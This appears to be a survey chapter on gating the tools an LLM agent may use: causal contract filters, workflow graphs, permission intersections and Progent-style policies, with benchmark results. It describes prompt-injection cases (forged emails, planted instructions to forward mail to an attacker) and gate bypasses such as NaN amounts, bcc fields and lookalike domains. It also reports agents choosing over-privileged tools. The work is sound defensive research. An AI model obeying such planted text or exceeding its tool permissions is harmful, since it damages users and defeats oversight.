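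These results make it doubtful that CMTF helps a strong model choose tools. The tests also measure little about choosing, because when only one tool is visible, the search has already selected it and the model only fills in arguments. Even the arguments may have mattered little in the original benchmark, where the environment returns a fixed output for each pair of task and tool. Since the contracts encode the correct path and the simulated tools do exactly what their contracts promise, a short script that always called the one visible tool should complete nearly every task. The 0.99 result does show that models will follow a correct plan. The better reason to filter tools for a strong model is to keep dangerous ones out of reach, but CMTF doesn't do that, because it treats search tools and deletion tools alike.

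### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

Iyer and Babu extend CMTF into Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG). They add a risk label to each contract and, if the tool is risky, a set α of authorization variables, which are facts that must be in the state before the agent may see the tool. Tools that only read or search are low risk. Reversible changes, such as moving a calendar event, are medium risk. Anything irreversible, visible to outsiders or involving money is high risk. When the annotators disagree about a tool, it gets the higher label.

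A medium- or high-risk tool becomes available only if

R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s.

For `send_email`, α is {`recipient_confirmed`}. A finished draft makes the tool executable, but the agent can't see the tool until the recipient is confirmed.

The scheme would be useless if Dana's forged email could confirm the recipient, so RACG adds a rule about provenance, or where a fact came from. It divides facts into trusted and untrusted and requires every authorization variable to be a trusted fact. Only a trusted producer, such as a user confirmation or a system check, may set these variables, and never a content producer, which is a tool that copies or summarizes outside material into the state.

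RACG also changes which path the search prefers. Instead of the shortest path, it looks for the path π with the lowest score:

score(π) = Σ c(t) + λ Σ risk(t)

Both sums run over the tools in the path. Each tool has a cost of 1 in the tests, and its risk is 0, 1 or 4 for low, medium or high. The operator sets λ according to how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a risk.

Suppose an agent can reach its goal in one step with a high-risk tool, or in three steps with low-risk tools. The risky path scores 1 + 4λ and the safe path scores 3. The search picks the path with the lower score, so it picks the safe path when 3 < 1 + 4λ, or λ > 0.5. At λ = 0.25 the scores are 2 and 3, so the search picks the risky tool. At λ = 2 they are 9 and 3, so it picks the safe path. In general, the threshold for λ is the number of extra steps in the safe path divided by 4.

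After choosing a path, RACG takes the first tool on it and checks its authorization variables. If any are missing, it withholds the tool and offers the lowest-risk trusted tool that could supply one, such as `confirm_recipient`. If no trusted tool can, RACG fails closed, meaning it offers no risky tool and reports that the user needs to step in.

### Testing RACG against planted instructions

Iyer and Babu measure a filter partly by the risky tools it leaves visible. The attack surface is the number of visible tools with medium or high risk. The weighted attack surface is the sum of their risk values, with a high-risk tool counting four times as much as a medium-risk one. Unauthorized exposure is the number of risky tools that are visible but not authorized. Suppose an agent can see `read_email`, `update_event` and `send_email`, and the state authorizes the update but not the sending. The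 attack surface is 2, the weighted attack surface is 1 + 4 = 5, and the unauthorized exposure is 1.

The test used the 102 earlier tasks and 80 new ones, each with a tempting high-risk tool. In the attack trials, a tool returned text containing a planted instruction. Each of the 80 new tasks was tested with three wordings of the instruction, for 240 trials per method. A scripted agent obeyed the instruction whenever the target tool was visible, which was meant to represent the worst case for any real model.

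| Tools shown | Attack surface per step | Weighted attack surface per step | Unauthorized exposures per task | Injection success | Over-blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.00 | 95.00 | 76.16 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Top ten by keyword | 2.66 | 7.77 | 5.51 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All executable tools | 1.51 | 4.74 | 3.11 | 0.75 | 0 |
| CMTF | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0 |
| RACG, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
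| RACG, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero success rates for injection follow from the design. RACG withholds the target tool at the moment of attack and the test environment runs only visible tools, so the attack fails whatever the agent does. This test could have revealed a bug in the software, which is worth checking for, but not a weakness in the idea. It was uncertain whether the agent could still do its work, but at λ = 2 it completed all 182 tasks.

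At λ = 0.5, RACG completed only 89% of the tasks. Over-blocking, which is the share of tasks that needed an authorized action and failed because the filter withheld the tool for it, reached 0.50. The failures came from 20 calendar tasks with a high-risk shortcut. With λ that low, the search chose the shortcut, the authorization check rejected it, and RACG stopped without trying the longer route that would have worked.

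Lowering λ to tolerate more risk therefore increased blocking, while injection success stayed at zero for every λ in the test. If λ is too low, the agent gives up because the search ignores α and authorization is checked only afterwards. If the search treated authorization variables as ordinary preconditions, it would never choose a path that the check must refuse, and λ would only express a preference between paths that work.

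Iyer and Babu then replaced the script with seven hosted models, from Claude Opus 4 to Nova 2 Lite, and ran 240 injection trials per method and model. Every model called the dangerous tool in exactly 25% of trials under CMTF and in none under RACG. They present this uniformity as confirmation, but it also shows that the models had almost nothing to decide. The 25% corresponds to the 20 shortcut tasks out of 80, where CMTF itself offered the dangerous tool as the next step. Where the provider allowed it, the software forced the models to call a tool. Because the dangerous tool was the only one on the list in those tasks, the models would presumably have called it without any planted instruction.

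The trials did not include a condition with every tool visible, which would have tested the models' own judgement. The paper's stated reason is the cost of sending about 100 tool descriptions with every call. The trials therefore don't show how many injections a current model would have refused without RACG, so they can't show how much protection RACG adds in practice. The paper names the lack of a test on an independent attack benchmark, such as AgentDojo, as the most important gap in its evidence.

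### Can reading an email count as approval?

RACG's protection against injection depends on the provenance rule. When Iyer and Babu removed the rule and let the planted text set the authorization variable, injection success under RACG rose from zero to 0.25, the same as under CMTF.

This worry applies to the paper's own list of trusted producers. In that list, `recipient_confirmed` can come from `confirm_recipient` or `read_email`, and `deletion_approved` comes from `read_email` for deleting an email and from `read_file` for deleting a file. But `read_email` brings the attacker's text into the context, and it is a content producer by the paper's own definition.

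Iyer and Babu answer that `read_email` sets the variable from verified metadata or an explicit user action, never from the text of the message. That defence is reasonable up to a point. A mail server can often verify which domain a message came from, and if the user has asked for a reply to Dana, a verified sender address is decent evidence of where the reply should go. An implementation could split the tool in two, with one part returning the verified address as a trusted fact and the other returning the message as untrusted text.

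Metadata can show who sent an email or when somebody last changed a file, but it can't show that the user wants either deleted. If reading a file is enough to approve its deletion, then `deletion_approved` only records that the agent has read the file. The authorization variable for `update_event` is `event_id`, which the tool needs anyway, so the authorization check adds nothing to the ordinary precondition. The 100% completion rate at λ = 2 is therefore somewhat flattering, because it depends partly on approvals that the agent can obtain by itself. If a person had to give them, the tasks might still finish, but with more interruptions, which the test didn't count.

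The filter checks whether `recipient_confirmed` is in the state but ignores its value. Once the user has confirmed Dana, `send_email` is therefore available for a message to anyone, and only a check on the arguments would catch a different address. The confirmation lasts for the rest of the task because the state never loses facts.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with stricter approval rules. Its graph has nodes for what the user has authorized and nodes for evidence, with edges recording which facts depend on which. Only an authenticated response from the user can add, change or withdraw authority. Tool results from a verified source count as evidence, which can satisfy a limit the user has set but can't raise that limit.

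If a user authorizes a flight for up to $100, the agent may book an $80 fare. If the fare rises to $120, the system marks everything it had worked out from the old price as out of date and asks the user about the extra $20, but leaves the approval for a second passenger unchanged. Under RACG, a variable such as `payment_confirmed` would have stayed in the state and kept the payment tool available. The stricter scheme needs a developer to write rules for each kind of task, covering which evidence matters and which consequences need separate approval. It also assumes that the screen where the user approves an action is trustworthy.

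### Risky choices without an attacker

Another reason to withhold powerful tools, besides planted instructions, is that agents may use them when an ordinary tool is enough. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark in which agents can complete each task with an ordinary tool but also have more powerful ones available. The agents often chose a powerful tool, and did so more often after an ordinary one had failed temporarily.

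*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) examines whether labels alone would help. In one of the 544 scenarios, the agent has to change an employee's manager. Three tools do this through the normal personnel system. Three others force the change, for example by writing directly to the database without any checks. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, and a second call works.

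The researchers added a note to each tool's description with a privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, and left all six tools available. This reduced the premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes in the same format about response times had no such effect. On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed use of the powerful tool until each ordinary tool had failed once. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better than either alone. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

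RACG would handle this example differently. Both kinds of tool reach the goal in one step. The ordinary tool makes a reversible change, so it would probably count as medium risk and score 1 + λ, while a powerful tool labelled high risk would score 1 + 4λ. The search would select the ordinary tool, which the agent could use once it was authorized. A failed call adds no facts to the state, so the filter would offer the same tool again, and the second call would succeed. If the personnel system were down all day, the agent would keep trying until it ran out of steps. That is probably the right way to fail when the task is to change a manager, though a user with an urgent request may disagree.

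### Where the contracts come from

Someone has to write and update a contract for every tool. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) used language models to infer the contracts for their 100-tool library. The contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation alone led CMTF to the right next tool in 84.1% of steps, and the filter offered no tools in 7.8%. A typical mistake was missing that a calendar search, documented as returning a list of events, yields the `event_id` that the next tool needs.

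The figure rose to 100% with records of actual tool runs that showed the state before and after each call. This is weak evidence of how well the method would work on real logs, because most of the records came from runs along the benchmark's correct paths, and the test also covered steps on correct paths. Real logs would include failures and detours, and might contain no examples of rarely used tools. The models also had to choose facts from a fixed vocabulary that the researchers had prepared. Agents completed 98.0% of tasks with contracts inferred from both documentation and run records, compared with 99.0% with handwritten contracts.

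The risk labels matter more for safety than the paths do. The models assigned the right label from documentation only about two-thirds of the time. A label that is too high causes an unnecessary confirmation, but one that is too low lets the tool bypass RACG's check. Parkinson and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label a different set of tools, and an independent human rater agreed with its privilege class for 82% of a sample of 150. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the rater put the tool in the highest class and the model put it one class lower, which is the dangerous kind of error. The inferred contracts in *Contract2Tool* also have no field for authorization variables, so a person would still have to decide what counts as approval for each risky tool.

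No group other than Babu, Iyer and their co-authors appears to have published a replication of CMTF or RACG. The nearest independent evidence concerns contracts in general. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) retrieves a shortlist of tools by meaning and removes those whose preconditions the current state doesn't meet. It does not search for a path to the goal, so the model still chooses among the remaining tools. After each call, it checks the result against the postcondition in the tool's contract and discards a result that fails before it can change the state.

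CMTF has no such check and assumes that a tool did what its contract specifies. If a search for the dentist appointment returned an error message, a careless implementation might store that message as `event_id` and offer `update_event` next. A postcondition requiring a valid identifier would prevent this.

Liu and colleagues tested their system on ToolBench, which has more than 16,000 tool interfaces, and on MCP-Universe, which uses tools from real services. With GPT-5.2, it completed 45.45% of MCP-Universe's tasks for managing code repositories, compared with 39.39% for the best competing method and 24.24% for a plain agent loop. The percentages fit a set of 33 tasks, which would mean it completed two more than the best competing method. It also led by a few points on most of the other measures, with all four models. These findings give some support for checking preconditions and results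 on realistic tools, whose documentation is messier than an invented library's. The experiments didn't test whether offering a single tool helps, or whether withholding risky tools stops an attack.

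## Restricting the order of actions with workflow graphs

Tool contracts fix the order of two tools only when one needs something the other produces. Many ordering rules don't come from such a dependency. An online shop's refund tool may need only an order number and an amount, so it becomes executable as soon as the agent has found the purchase, even if the shop wants an eligibility check first. A developer can enforce that check with an authorization variable, or write down the whole permitted procedure as a workflow graph.

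### A refund agent as a state machine

A workflow graph is a kind of state machine. One node is current at any moment, and the edges are the permitted moves between nodes. In the graph below, each node is a stage of the task, and each edge is a tool call and its result. The candidate set at each stage contains only the tools on that stage's outgoing edges, and the result of the call determines the next stage.

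| Current stage | Candidate set | Next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `identify_customer` | Customer known |
| Customer known | `find_order` | Order found |
| Order found | `check_eligibility` | Eligible, or Not eligible |
| Eligible | `issue_refund` | Refunded |
| Not eligible | none | none |
| Refunded | none | task complete |

Suppose the agent has found the order, and the customer claims that somebody already approved the refund by phone. This leads the model to call `issue_refund` with a valid order number and a valid amount. The gate rejects the call because no edge leads from "Order found" to "Refunded". The agent stays in "Order found", with `check_eligibility` as its only candidate. The developer didn't have to anticipate the customer's claim, because the gate's decision doesn't depend on why the model made the call.

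The table also mistakenly sends the agent to a stage with no candidates if the customer isn't eligible, so it can't explain the decision or pass the case to a person. Software can find such dead ends by following the edges backwards from the final stages, since any stage it never reaches has no route to an ending. This check won't detect that `find_order` may return nothing, because the table has no row for that result. The developer has to list every result each tool can return.

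The current stage also records very little about the agent's earlier actions. If a customer has two orders, the agent could check the eligibility of a $20 book and then refund a $900 laptop, and both calls would follow the graph. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) addresses this with a Petri net, a graph in which actions produce and consume marks. An approval produces one mark and a refund consumes one, so refunds can never outnumber approvals. A mark can also carry a label, such as an order number, that the refund has to match.

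### Rules in place of a complete graph

Graphs grow quickly when the order is partly free. If five checks must come before a refund but can happen in any order, the graph needs 2⁵ = 32 nodes to record which of them are complete. The developer can write separate rules instead. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, which turns each rule into its own small state machine and runs them all side by side. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about order, one rule might be

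¬refund U approval

where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The rule forbids refunds until an approval has occurred, and its machine needs only to remember whether one has. Rules can also limit arguments. In one example with a $42 limit, ContrAgent rejects a $50 refund even after approval. Like a blocklist, though, a set of rules leaves open any action that no rule forbids.

Some rules also require an action, and a gate can't make the agent act. ContrAgent can enforce "the next call must be a confirmation" by rejecting any other call. But if the confirmation may come at any later time, no call breaks the rule, so ContrAgent can only remind the agent and record a failure if the session ends without a confirmation.

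Xiao and colleagues tested the system on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven areas, such as banking and hotels, each with a written procedure. The agent should complete the tasks that the procedure permits and not those it forbids.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
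| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, and a current model might follow a written procedure better. With the procedure in its prompt, the agent failed mostly by refusing permitted tasks, and it completed only 18% of those with ten or more constraints. With a weaker model, prompting blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's rules came from the same procedures that define the benchmark's correct answers, so the test is better evidence of how well the system enforces good rules than of how hard they are to write.

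### What a supervisor can and cannot refuse

A gate can block actions the agent proposes, but it cannot block outside events such as a bank's payment or a fraud alert. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham built supervisory control theory around this distinction in the 1980s. In the theory, a supervisor can disable controllable events but not uncontrollable ones, and it can never force an event to happen. The problem is to determine whether some supervisor can keep the system out of forbidden states, whatever uncontrollable events occur, while always leaving a way to finish.

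Gu and Zhu apply this theory to LLM agents. They treat tool calls, messages and memory writes as controllable, and tool results, human decisions and outside incidents as uncontrollable. Their method computes the set K of states that the agent may safely enter:

1. Start with every state that isn't forbidden.
2. Remove each state from which an uncontrollable event leads out of the set.
3. Remove each state from which the agent can't reach an ending without leaving the set.
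4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If the starting state is still in K, a suitable supervisor exists. The least restrictive one permits a call exactly when it is possible in the current state and leads to a state in K. Gu and Zhu adapt a classical proof that no supervisor can permit more calls while staying safe and keeping an ending available.

Suppose the bank takes an hour to pay after `issue_refund`, a fraud alert can freeze the customer's account at any time, and the state "paid while frozen" is forbidden. The method removes "processing while frozen", because the bank's payment leads from there to the forbidden state. It then removes "processing", because an alert leads from there to "processing while frozen". The supervisor must therefore refuse `issue_refund` every time, even when the account isn't frozen, so no customer gets a refund.

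The method may still report that a suitable supervisor exists, because Gu and Zhu count handing the task to a person as an ending, and the agent may always be able to do that. A developer therefore has to check separately that the ending she wants is reachable from the starting state.

The solution in this example is to change the tools. If `prepare_refund` starts the hour of processing and `release_refund` then pays at once, the gate can refuse the release after an alert. Gu and Zhu reach the same conclusion about an agent that deploys software. An incident may freeze all releases after a deployment has begun, so safe deployment requires a later step that the supervisor can still refuse.

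Refusals also lead to extra model calls, because a refused agent usually tries again. Suppose that half the time, the agent opens the customer's attachments before checking eligibility. An instruction planted in the attachments then makes it request a forbidden refund in 90% of its attempts, until it moves on. The supervisor refuses an average of nine requests each time the agent opens the attachments, or 4.5 per task. A stricter supervisor that never lets the agent open them is just as safe and averages one refusal per task. Gu and Zhu show that this gap can be arbitrarily large. The calculation assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

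The safety proof applies to the running system only if the graph describes that system correctly. If nobody reports the fraud alert to the gate, the gate will release the refund. If the agent has a shell and can contact the bank directly, it can bypass the gate.

### Graphs learned from past use

Other tool graphs help an agent find a useful next step but don't restrict what it may do. *Graph-Augmented Large Language Model Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys several of them. ControlLLM links tools through their inputs and outputs, then searches the graph for a chain of tools that would carry out the request. ToolNet weights each link and updates the weights based on earlier use. In the shop, a graph based only on data flow would include the forbidden shortcut from `find_order` to `issue_refund`, because `find_order` returns the order number that `issue_refund` needs.

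Jia and Li (2026), in *AutoTool*, use such links to avoid calling the model. They recorded 6,014 tool calls by an agent performing simulated science experiments and found that its next action was often predictable. After `go to`, for example, the next action was `look around` 88.7% of the time. Knowing the previous two actions reduced the uncertainty about the next one from 3.50 bits to 1.93, which is roughly like narrowing a choice from eleven equally likely tools to four.

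AutoTool scores each possible next tool t by

score(t) = (1 − α) · frequency(t) + α · relevance(t)

where frequency measures how often t has followed the recent calls, relevance measures how well its description fits the agent's current thinking, and α sets the balance between them. If the best score passes a threshold, AutoTool tries to fill in the arguments from earlier results and the agent's current state. If it can fill in all of them, it runs the tool without consulting the model. It never does this twice in a row or for more than 30% of actions. Across three benchmarks, AutoTool reduced model calls by about 15–25%, and the agents made about as much progress on most tasks as before.

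A high frequency shows only that agents have often done something. Suppose the shop's earlier agents skipped the eligibility check for most orders. The link from `find_order` to `issue_refund` would then be the strongest one leaving `find_order`, and AutoTool could issue a refund that the model never chose. Agents might also always be permitted to transfer to the fraud team but have done so only twice. Feedback about whether calls succeed would not correct the weights, because a refund that breaks the shop's rules still goes through. Frequencies can safely rank the calls that a separate permission graph allows, but they can't replace that graph.

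### Graphs that change with experience

*Procedural Graphs* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph that software revises automatically. Each edge means that one step may follow another, and includes notes on when to take it, how to proceed and what to avoid. Before each action, the software matches the agent's last call to a node and collects the edges up to two steps ahead. A model turns these edges into advice, which the software adds to the agent's prompt. The agent can ignore the advice, and nothing blocks a call that has no edge, so the graph does not change the set of candidate actions.

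To revise the graph, the software runs the agent on a batch of training tasks. A model compares the failures with the successes and proposes nodes and edges to add or delete. The new graph replaces the old one if it scores at least as well on separate validation tasks. The software records rejected changes so that the model can avoid proposing them again.

This would be a risky way to maintain a graph of permissions. If none of the validation tasks involved an ineligible customer, deleting `check_eligibility` wouldn't lower the score, so the software would accept the deletion.

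The graph worked fairly well as a source of advice. Lu and colleagues compared it with a plain agent and six other ways of reusing past experience, on six benchmarks with four models each. The graph came first or joint first in 21 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and model. Its largest lead over the best competing method was nine points, 67% to 58%, on a function-calling benchmark, though the confidence intervals overlapped. On a question-answering benchmark, it ranged from 0.9 points behind the best competing method to 1.3 points ahead.

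A bad graph can make an agent much less successful. In a test on 56 long conversations, the agent succeeded in 87.50% without a graph and 58.93% with a handwritten one, a drop of 16 conversations, even though it was free to ignore the graph's advice. If a gate had enforced the graph, the agent would have had no way around the graph's mistakes. Repeated revision of the same graph raised success to 92.86%, and a graph that the software built up from a minimal start reached 91.07%, but these are gains of only three and two conversations over having no graph.

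### A graph for each request

A general assistant may receive any request, so nobody can draw its workflow graph in advance. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) instead has a model draw a graph for each task. The model uses the user's request, the agent's system message and the full list of tools. It draws the graph before the agent has read any emails or web pages, so text planted in them can't add anything to the graph.

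For each step of its plan, the model lists the tools needed and any limits on their arguments that follow from the request, such as a named recipient. It puts one step before another only if the second needs the first one's result or the user asked for that order. Ordinary code then checks every call, blocking tools that aren't in the plan and calls that come too early, and flagging arguments outside the limits for review. In one task, the user asks for the names and email addresses of an event's invitees, and the event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The plan has only calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocks `send_email`.

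Shavit tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in what an agent reads while it does office, travel and banking tasks. The test replayed logs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o and assumed that flagging or blocking a call stops the attack. When GPT-5.2 ran live with no defence, it followed none of 20 planted instructions, so the figures below describe protection for an older model that was easier to mislead.

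| Checks applied | Attacks that succeed | Legitimate tasks flagged or blocked | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 10.2% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 5.5% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools and order | 8.1% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Tools, arguments, order and others | 3.3% | 40.4% | 31.1% |

The full system caught 89.4% of the malicious calls, most of them because the tool wasn't in the plan or the call came too early. The order checks blocked the most legitimate work relative to the protection they added. Compared with checking tools and arguments alone, the full system lowered attack success by 2.2 points but nearly doubled the share of legitimate tasks blocked. The order in the refund graph is the shop's own rule, so an agent that departs from it has done something wrong. Shavit's graphs instead use a model's guess about the order in which the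 agent will work, and a different order may be just as good.

Some of this blocking of legitimate tasks is avoidable. Shavit let the agent use tools that only read the user's own data without any check, because an attack does damage when the agent writes or sends something. Opening a web page still needed a check, since the address can leak data. With this exemption and no checks on the order of actions, the system blocked 8.8% of legitimate tasks, and 4.3% of attacks reached a harmful step.

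A reasoning model then reviewed the calls that the code had flagged or blocked, without seeing any tool results. In a test on one set of graphs, the review lowered the share of legitimate tasks with a flagged or blocked call from 27.6% to 21.1%, and the model released none of the 226 harmful calls it reviewed.

AgentDojo includes a simpler defence, in which a model chooses the tools for the whole task before the agent starts, but nothing checks the order of the tool calls. With this defence, 6.5% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did with no defence.

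## Permission rules and the gate that enforces them

The refund graph lets the agent call `issue_refund` after an eligibility check, no matter who started the task. But the shop may let only senior staff issue refunds, and it may not trust the agent with refunds above $100. Such permissions come from different people, so a gate has to combine them. The safe way is to allow only the actions that all of them allow.

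Suppose the user asks the email agent to summarize Dana's email about the budget, forward it to Lee and then delete it. The company has barred this user from deleting mail during an audit. The administrator who set up the agent never gave it permission to forward anything.

| Tool | User's rights | Agent's grant | Task's scope | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_emails` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
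| `read_email` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `summarize_email` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `send_email` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `forward_email` | yes | no | yes | no |
| `delete_email` | no | yes | yes | no |

The permitted set is P = U ∩ G ∩ K, where U contains the tools the user may use, G the tools in the agent's grant and K the tools the task needs. The candidate set V_t contains the members of P that are reachable now. Here the agent can write the summary, but it has to tell the user that it couldn't forward or delete the email.

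Each excluded tool fails in only one column, so ignoring any column would allow a tool that should be excluded. For example, an agent that logs in with its own powerful account might delete mail for a user who isn't allowed to delete it.

The task's scope is the hardest of the three to obtain. The user's rights and the agent's grant already exist as accounts and settings, but someone has to work out the scope from each request. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarize issues from one engineering project but holds a credential that can read many. If the agent reads issues from the wrong project, the server allows it because the credential covers that project too. An automated analysis in *SkillScope* (2026) found actions beyond the user's task in 6,590 of 68,312 agent skills, which are packages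 of instructions and code that extend an agent.

### Rules about arguments

The ban on forwarding works in this example only because `send_email` is unavailable too. If the user had also asked for a reply to Dana, the agent could have pasted her text into a new message to Lee. To prevent that, the gate needs a rule about the arguments of `send_email` as well as one about the tool itself.

A company might allow `send_email` only when every recipient's address ends in `@example.com`. The intersection then applies to complete calls, including their arguments. If the company allows mail to any colleague and the task allows mail only to Dana, the agent can write only to Dana, and only if she works at the company. The gate checks each proposed message against both rules.

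Small mistakes in such rules can let harmful actions through. A rule that checks the `to` field but not `bcc` lets the agent copy in the attacker. A rule that accepts any address containing "example.com" also accepts `eve@example.com.evil.net`.

Many existing permission systems don't restrict an action's arguments. OAuth, a standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, describes that access in units called scopes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) objects that a scope covers a type of operation, such as making a transfer, but not the values in a particular request. An application with permission to send mail can therefore send it to any recipient.

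Agent frameworks have the same gap by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. In all three, the developer chooses which tools or actions to offer, but no default check compares the argument values with a policy before the call runs. In a test with a simulated payment service, LangChain carried out a call that replaced a merchant's payout account with the attacker's. The call went through because the account number had the right type.

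Developers can add the missing check themselves. Mellafe Zuvic's gate requires a listed tool, approved values for restricted arguments, and an amount between zero and a ceiling. An early version blocked amounts above the ceiling but let through NaN ("not a number"), because testing whether NaN is greater than the ceiling returns false. The corrected version requires a finite number in the permitted range, so it rejects unexpected values.

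Some toolkits let developers add such code. Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, runs a developer's function before each call and lets the function block the call. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) builds a gate on Pi. An Internet-Draft on tool dispatch at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an individual proposal, not a standard.

### Asking the user

A gate can also ask the user to grant permissions as the agent needs them. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes how products did this in late 2025. Claude asked before every call to a custom MCP server. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran low-risk actions by itself and asked about high-risk ones, such as network access. ChatGPT and Claude asked once when a user connected Gmail or Slack, and later calls needed no approval. Agents that people built themselves often had no confirmation step.

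Users tire of frequent permission requests, but if they are asked only once at the start, they must approve access before they know what the agent will do with it. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *AGENTAO*, treat this choice as a runtime setting. The model only proposes actions, and the host application's permission mode determines whether they run or need confirmation. The paper gives no formal safety guarantee for this design.

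MiniScope tries to ask fewer and better questions by using the scopes that services have already defined. The agent first submits a plan of its calls. A solver then chooses the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan:

minimize Σ cost(v) · x_v, with at least one chosen scope allowing each planned call.

Here x_v is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and cost(v) is the number of methods that the scope allows. Choosing the smallest scope for each call separately can allow more methods than necessary. For example, if a plan needs methods a and b, and the available scopes are {a, x}, {b, y} and {a, b, z}, the smallest scopes for a and b allow four methods together, while {a, b, z} covers both and allows only three. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorized by more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

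If the plan needs a scope that the agent doesn't have, MiniScope prompts the user to allow it once, for the session or always, or to refuse it. MiniScope then checks every call against the granted scopes and attaches the user's real credentials only after the call passes. The agent never holds those credentials, so it can't bypass the check.

The number of methods is a rough measure of risk, since one method that deletes a mailbox can do more harm than ten that read it. Permission to read only the user's own calendar events also counts as broader than permission to read events in general, because the former supports more methods. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also points out that there may be no single smallest set. If a plan needs only method a, the scopes {a, x} and {a, y} are both minimal, and neither contains the other. MiniScope would rate the two as equally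 risky, although x might be harmless and y dangerous.

Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that users had to confirm 18–60% of the time, depending on their habits. In their example of an attack, the user asks for a reply to an email, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope requests full access to send and delete mail, and the user refuses. The refusal blocks both the deletion and the reply, because one request covered both. If the planted text had instead asked for a message to a different recipient, the user would have seen nothing unusual, because MiniScope doesn't restrict arguments within a scope.

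### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate whose rules cover tool-call arguments and change as the task proceeds. A language model writes the rules, and ordinary code enforces them.

Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and gives conditions on its arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, test whether a value is on a list, or match a text pattern. When the agent proposes a call, the gate does the following:

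1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. If the conditions of any "forbid" rule hold, it blocks the call.
3. Otherwise, if the conditions of any "allow" rule hold, it runs the call.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

A blocked call can end the session or go to the user for a decision. By default, the agent receives an error message with the reason and a reminder of the original task, so it can try something else.

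In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to carry out the requests in Alice's email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The model writes the first policy, P₁, from the user's request and the list of tools. P₁ allows only a search for an email with that sender and subject. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes P₂, which adds tools for reading mail, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages. After the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, P₃ restricts messages to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. No rule in the policy allows `send_email`, so the gate blocks the call, and the agent continues and posts the summary.

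The change from P₁ to P₂ was legitimate, but it also came from text in an email. An attacker could try to add `send_email` in the same way. An earlier criticism, in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), was that planted text in a tool result could cause an update to loosen the policy. Progent's third version, from May 2026, addresses this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

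A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The solver looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would block. If it finds one, the update expands permissions and needs approval. If there is none, the update can only remove permissions. Shi and colleagues call the result monotonic confinement, because the set of allowed calls can't grow between approvals.

This guarantee does not prevent an attacker from influencing how permissions are narrowed. P₂ allowed Slack messages to anyone, so a malicious tool result could have led the model to restrict the recipient to `eve` instead of `alice`. The solver would have accepted that change because it allows no new calls, and the attacker would have been the only permitted recipient.

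An organization can add generic policies that apply to every task. The gate checks these first and uses the task's policy only if they neither allow nor forbid the call. A generic policy therefore overrides the task's policy, whether it forbids a call or allows it. For example, if a company allows mail to colleagues in general, the agent can send such mail during a task that only needs a summary. If the gate used the intersection of the two policies instead, both would have to allow the call.

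With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

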